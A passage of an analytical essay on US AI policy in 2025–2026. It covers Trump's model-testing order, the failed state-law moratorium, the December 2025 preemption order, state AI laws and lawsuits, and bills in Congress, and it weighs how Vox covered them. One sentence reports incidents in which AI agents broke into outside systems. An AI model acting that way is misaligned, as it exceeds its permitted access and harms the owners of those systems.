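As the table shows, PPC Land (2026), a marketing news site, was misleading when it wrote that the new review "closely mirrors" the requirement Trump had revoked. The 2026 review is weaker, because a company can refuse it, and it leaves out biological weapons and loss of control, the dangers that most worry effective altruists. But it gives officials the chance to test a model themselves, which Biden never required, instead of reading the developer's account of it. PPC Land also counted the 30 days back from a model's public release, but the order counts them from its release to trusted partners, which should come earlier.

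The NSA's tests avoid one weakness of Biden's fixed threshold, because a test of ability can identify dangerous models however much computation went into them. But anyone could check a model's estimated training computation against Biden's threshold of 10²⁶, whereas the NSA's tests are secret, so outsiders can't tell whether the agency has set a sensible standard or applied it fairly.

Lawyers and policy analysts disagreed about how much the order would matter. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) stressed the new institutions behind the voluntary language and called the order the administration's first direct engagement with testing frontier models before release. CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* described it as timid and unlikely to change what companies did. CSIS has the stronger case, at least in the short run. Five leading developers had already agreed to let CAISI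 test their models, and earlier drafts had offered the government up to 90 days of access, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026).

Within about ten days, the government took a much harsher step without using the framework: it barred foreigners from using Claude Fable 5, the public version of Anthropic's newest Mythos model. The Brennan Center (2026) called the ban "chaotic". In the R Street Institute's *Trump promised to bring order to AI oversight. That lasted 2 weeks* (2026), Adam Thierer, who had also criticised Biden's order, said the administration's priority was apparently "taking down Anthropic" and warned that officials could single out companies they disliked. Biden's order applied one published threshold to every developer, though free-market critics rarely give it credit for this. Trump's clause against licensing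 limits only the section it appears in, so it did not protect Anthropic from the ban.

### Promises again

In autumn 2026 the administration still preferred voluntary promises, even after a run of serious incidents in which AI agents had broken into outside systems. On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page accord at the White House that Trump called "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that the accord calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. The same day, Vance said the administration would rather work with AI companies than regulate them, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026). Trump also ordered the government to replace the term "artificial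 intelligence" with "super intelligence".

The accord mentions possible future "laws or regulations", which leaves room for something stricter. Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, while Anthropic's Dario Amodei called the accord only "a start". Four of the six signatories (Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) had made similar promises to Biden in July 2023, three months before he added a legal reporting requirement.

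## How did Vox report the attempts to block state AI laws?

While Washington relied mostly on voluntary promises from companies, states were passing binding AI laws. At least 38 states had enacted one by late 2025, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump's Executive Order on AI Creates a Dangerous Regulatory Vacuum*. Republicans in Congress tried to block these laws in 2025, and Trump took up the effort that December. Future Perfect covered the budget bill that carried the first attempt, and Vox's daily podcast covered Trump's order.

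### The ten-year moratorium

In May 2025, House Republicans added a clause to the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, their tax and spending bill, that would have barred states and cities for ten years from enforcing "any law or regulation regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. The American Spectator quoted that passage with alarm in *The Big Beautiful Bill's Moratorium on AI Regulation Is Dangerous*. Automated decision systems include ordinary software that scores job applicants or tenants, so the clause covered much more than chatbots. *Trump's 'big, beautiful' bill could block states from regulating AI* (Brown and O'Brien, 2025) reported that the clause surprised people who follow the technology industry and outraged state governments.

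R Street Institute's *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium* classified this as express preemption, meaning Congress would state which laws it was overriding instead of leaving courts to look for conflicts. Laws that apply to everyone, such as those against fraud, would have stayed in force.

The House passed the bill on 22 May by 215 votes to 214. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican who had voted for it, later said she would have voted no if she had known about the AI clause.

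The Senate had to rewrite the clause because Republicans were using reconciliation, a procedure that lets a simple majority pass budget measures. Senate rules bar provisions from such a bill if their effect on the budget is merely incidental, and a plain ban on state laws would probably have failed that test. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chaired the Commerce Committee, therefore made the ban a condition of receiving federal broadband money, as the Center for AI Safety's *Senate Removes State AI Regulation Moratorium* describes. A state could keep regulating AI if it gave up the money.

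The threat shrank as the Senate's parliamentarian, who interprets its rules, examined the text. She approved it, then reopened discussions a few days later. According to *Washington is waking up to AGI*, an issue of Shakeel Hashim's AI newsletter Transformer, she seemed to want the text to make clear that states risked losing only their share of a new $500 million, not of the whole $42.5 billion programme. That share averages about $10 million per state, and Hashim thought California and New York might decide that regulating AI was worth the loss.

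| Version | Length | Consequence for state AI laws | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| House, May 2025 | Ten years | States could not enforce them | Generally applicable laws |
| Senate, June 2025 | Ten years | States that enforced them lost new broadband money | Generally applicable laws |
| Blackburn and Cruz, 29 June 2025 | Five years | States that enforced them lost new broadband money | Also some laws on child safety and on creators' likenesses |

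The compromise on 29 June was meant to win over Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, whose state protects musicians against AI imitations. It lasted about a day. Transformer's *Who really won the moratorium fight?* recounts how the legal group LawAI found the text might not protect the laws Blackburn cared about, while Steve Bannon and other right-wing populists pressed her to change her mind. She withdrew from the compromise on Monday night and backed an amendment to delete the moratorium. Cruz saw that he had lost and endorsed the amendment too. The Senate passed it 99–1 on 1 July, and only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voted against it.

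That margin exaggerates the opposition, since even the moratorium's author voted to remove it. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI #123*, thought the moratorium had come "dangerously close to passing". Hashim gave AI safety groups much of the credit for its defeat, but called the result a victory more for opponents of the technology industry than for AI safety. Many of those opponents were worried about children, and Blackburn had been ready to accept a moratorium that spared the laws she valued. Hashim bet that a moratorium blocking only state rules on extreme risks would have passed.

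### Matthews on the budget bill

On 2 July 2025, Dylan Matthews assessed the bill in the Future Perfect article *The One Big Beautiful Bill is one big disaster for AI*. He began with a 25 June hearing of the House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party. Members of both parties discussed artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match people at most intellectual work, and superintelligence, which would surpass them.

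Jill Tokuda, a Hawaii Democrat, warned that a country's "loss of control" could create an independent AI that threatens every nation. Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, predicted that AI systems would soon do their own research and development. Dusty Johnson, a South Dakota Republican, said that "anybody who doesn't feel urgency around this issue is not paying attention".

Matthews wrote that Tokuda "expressed fear". In the longer excerpts in Transformer, she asks a witness whether such a loss of control was possible, so his wording is slightly stronger than hers. But he was right about the mood of the hearing, where Raja Krishnamoorthi, the committee's senior Democrat, said no AI should be released until "we know it's safe" and described a bill that would require AGI to be aligned with human values.

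Matthews contrasted this with the bill Senate Republicans were finishing that same day, which cut the safety net, in some places more deeply than the House had. They also tried to add a new tax on clean energy, "unsuccessfully, thank goodness", as he put it. Both issues matter for AI because people will need public health insurance and help with food if the technology puts many of them out of work, and data centres need a great deal of new electricity.

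Matthews's energy argument has held up well. Transformer credited him with setting out provisions that would make data centres harder to power. Nine days after his article, Semafor's *How Trump's megabill could slow AI progress in US* (2025) reached a similar conclusion about losing tax credits for renewable energy, and said there was "no possible way" to power the planned expansion without solar. That is a little too strong, because companies can also burn gas, but buyers of new gas turbines already faced waits of several years.

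The energy complaint fits awkwardly with the hearing, though. A reader who fears that people will lose control of advanced AI might be relieved if American data centres ran short of power, unless China would then build the same systems first. By counting slower construction as part of the disaster, Matthews came closer to Washington's usual view of the race with China than one might expect from a section known for its warnings about AI. His opening complaints did not include the moratorium, perhaps because the Senate had removed it the day before.

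### The December 2025 order

Republicans soon tried again. In November, House leaders considered adding preemption to the annual defence bill (Alvarez, *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks*, 2025). Trump publicly called for a single federal standard, and a few days later someone leaked a draft executive order against state AI laws (Reason, 2025). Congress left preemption out of the defence bill, and Trump signed a revised order on 11 December. Republican populists had sent the White House two alternative drafts that week without success (Axios, *Trump signs executive order targeting state AI laws*, 2025).

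At the signing, Trump said AI developers needed "a central source of approval" (Hendrix, 2025, *Trump Signs Executive Order To Combat State AI Regulation*). This was an odd way to describe the problem, because California's SB 53, one of the most important state laws on advanced AI, requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents but doesn't require them to get the state's approval before releasing a model.

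Since Trump could not cancel state laws himself, he used other levers, which Loeb & Loeb's *President Trump's Executive Order on "Ensuring a National Policy Framework* (2025) described for the law firm's clients. There were four main ones:

- **Lawsuits.** The Justice Department had to form a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws.
- **A list.** The Commerce Department had 90 days to identify state laws it considered onerous.
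- **Money.** States with onerous laws would lose access to broadband funds left over after they had paid for their networks. Agencies also had to consider similar conditions on other grants.
- **A bill.** Trump's advisers had to draft a federal law that would override conflicting state laws.

The task force has limited power because, as the Brennan Center pointed out, an executive order gives the government no new right to sue. Its lawyers must show that a state law violates the Constitution or an existing federal statute. They could argue that a state law burdens interstate commerce, but that argument became harder to win in 2023, when the Supreme Court upheld California's ban on pork from tightly confined pigs even though most of the affected farms were in other states. The funding condition is also open to challenge. It resembles the one the Senate had just rejected 99–1, and states can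 argue that only Congress may attach it.

Lawyers and advocates disagreed about the exemptions. Hayes, Schenck and colleagues (2025), in *White House Executive Order Creates National AI Policy, Overriding States*, wrote that laws on children and on states' own use of AI would not be invalidated. Center for American Progress' *President Trump's AI National Policy Executive Order Is an Unambiguous Threat* argued that the order did not keep the administration's promise to spare child safety and data centre laws. The Center is right about the text, because the exemptions restrict only the bill that Trump's advisers were to draft. They do not stop the task force from suing over a law that protects children.

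Vox's daily podcast, "Today, Explained", covered the order on 17 December in *AI: 1 — Humanity: 0* (2025), a 26-minute episode hosted by Noel King. The podcast team produced it, not Future Perfect. Vox's description said the order made it harder for states to regulate AI, "giving a powerful industry even more power". That is a defensible reading of what Trump wanted. Vox was less careful with the title, which presents the outcome as settled before any court had ruled and a gain for AI companies as a defeat for humanity. Future Perfect's own response to the order is less clear.

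### The arguments about state laws

AI companies sell the same product in every state. Supporters of preemption argue that if fifty legislatures write different rules, a company must either follow them all or build its product to suit the strictest, which would let one state effectively govern the rest. Large companies can more easily afford lawyers to deal with these rules than small ones can. Andrew Ng, a prominent AI researcher and entrepreneur, regretted the moratorium's defeat for similar reasons in *How The U.S. "One Big Beautiful Bill" Will Shape AI Regulation*. He predicted a shifting patchwork of laws that would hamper innovation and bring lesser benefits.

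They add that the Constitution gives Congress the job of regulating commerce between states, and that delay helps China. They reply to the charge of lawlessness that existing law would still apply. Reason Foundation's *A moratorium on state laws targeting AI would safeguard innovation* stresses that the 2025 proposal exempted generally applicable state laws, and argues that governments should enforce those before writing special rules for AI.

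Congress has passed no comprehensive AI law, so opponents argue that removing state rules would leave nothing in their place. AI Frontiers called the moratorium "a prohibition, not preemption", because Congress normally replaces the state rules it displaces. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) made the same distinction and concluded that blocking all state AI laws was probably unnecessary for now, though it favoured some federal action on national security risks. CSIS's *Targeting State AI Laws Undermines, Rather than Advances, U.S. Technology Leadership* raised the same objection to the December order.

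The two sides partly disagree about facts. AI Frontiers said it knew of no case in which a company could not obey two states' AI laws at once. It conceded that following both may be expensive, and the NYU Stern Center also accepted that the patchwork of state laws causes real problems. The case against blocking these laws therefore requires only that their benefits exceed their cost until Congress acts.

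Whether existing law is enough depends on the harm. A rejected job applicant can already sue for discrimination, whether a person or a program made the decision, although she may never learn that a program was involved. Existing law is much less useful against a catastrophe, because it mostly applies after someone has been hurt and does not require developers to publish their safety plans beforehand. The supporters' argument is therefore stronger against broad laws on automated decisions than against laws like SB 53. SB 53 also places its main duties on companies that can easily afford them.

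Vox's presentation of the podcast favoured the opponents, especially their worry about corporate power. Neither the title nor the description mentions the cost of fifty sets of rules. Matthews gave more room to the supporters' concern about China, choosing a hearing on that subject and objecting to policies that would slow American data centres. But he used that concern to criticise the Republican bill, not to defend preemption.

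### What the states and the courts did next

Levy (2026) reported in *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* that six months after Trump signed the order, states were regulating AI more than before. Legislators had mostly given up on sweeping bills, some of which governors had vetoed, and turned to narrower subjects such as chatbots that talk to children, employers' use of AI and the prevention of catastrophes. According to *Who gets to regulate AI?*, an unsigned Addicting Info explainer from October 2026, New York and Illinois also passed laws aimed at the largest developers.

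Colorado is the best evidence for the podcast's claim that regulating AI would become harder. Its 2024 law would have made companies assess and manage the risk that AI systems discriminate in decisions about jobs, loans and housing. In April 2026 Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block the law, and the Justice Department joined the case. The department argued that companies could avoid unequal outcomes only by taking race, sex and religion into account, which would violate the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection.

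Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement on 14 May, before any court had ruled. From January 2027, companies must tell people when such a system helps make an important decision about them, explain an unfavourable decision within 30 days and, where commercially reasonable, offer human review. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reported that the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, complained that the rewrite removed "many important safety and testing requirements". Federal pressure probably contributed to the change, but Colorado had already delayed the 2024 law after heavy criticism from industry.

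The Federal Trade Commission then targeted Colorado's old law, which the state had already repealed, as Sequeira (2026) pointed out in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*. On 1 July, the commission sought comments on a policy statement under which a law like Colorado's would be "impliedly preempted" wherever it conflicted with federal regulation. EPIC told the commission that it had no authority to preempt state law.

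Minnesota went ahead with a ban on technology that turns ordinary pictures of people into fake nudes, with penalties of $500,000 per violation. xAI sued on 27 July, five days before the ban took effect, arguing that it violated freedom of speech. The Justice Department filed in support of xAI, according to *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban* (Constantin, 2026). The filing shows that the administration opposed more than just rules that might slow down AI research. Trump himself had signed a federal law in 2025 against publishing such images.

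On 4 September a federal judge refused to suspend the ban. Law360's *Musk's XAI Can't Block Minn. Ban On Image 'Nudification'* reported that he found "without hesitation" that the balance of interests favoured the state. But AI Challenge Watch's case page, *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, attributes the decision mainly to xAI's delay in suing and its failure to show irreparable harm, so the ruling is only limited evidence of how courts will treat the free speech argument. xAI has appealed.

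### The bills in Congress

On 4 June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft of the Great American AI Act. It would block state laws on AI development for three years and require twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind. The headline of Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) is misleading because the freeze covers rules on developing models, as GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) explains. Most businesses that merely use AI fall outside the draft's direct scope, according to PYMNTS's *Draft AI Legislation Seeks to Plot a Path Around Political Opposition* (2026).

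The draft answered the main objection to the moratorium by offering federal rules to replace state ones. It also limited preemption to model development, which made it a rough test of Hashim's prediction that a moratorium on extreme-risk laws alone would have passed. House Democrats still rejected it within hours, labour unions and consumer advocates opposed it, and a safety group said in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

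Obernolte and Trahan are also behind a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. It would bar states from placing new obligations on AI developers to disclose risks, undergo outside audits or report incidents. States could still protect minors and regulate businesses that use AI. Since disclosure and incident reports are also central to SB 53, the FRONTIER Act would limit states in the area where the case for special AI laws is strongest.

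In September, House party leaders still disagreed about whether Congress should act. NPR's *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (2026) reported that Speaker Mike Johnson wanted AI companies to regulate themselves, while Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries called for immediate legislation. News From The States' *'Dumbfounds us all'* (2026) judged that before the November elections Congress could plausibly pass only a fairly weak measure on electricity costs.

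Klaassen, Klonick and Smith (2026) report in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* that Democrats won those elections and will control both chambers from January 2027. They expect the patchwork of state laws to survive. On 19 November Trahan proposed changing the FRONTIER Act to set a floor, as the federal minimum wage does. States could keep laws more protective than the Act, which would override only weaker ones. This would meet the opponents' main objection but do little for companies that want a single set of rules, because California could still go further than Congress. Someone would also have to decide which of two different laws protects people more.

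Trump wants a "minimally burdensome" national standard and could veto a stricter bill. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, sees a possible veto as a reason for the new Congress to settle for light regulation. Overriding a veto would take two-thirds of both chambers, including many Republicans.
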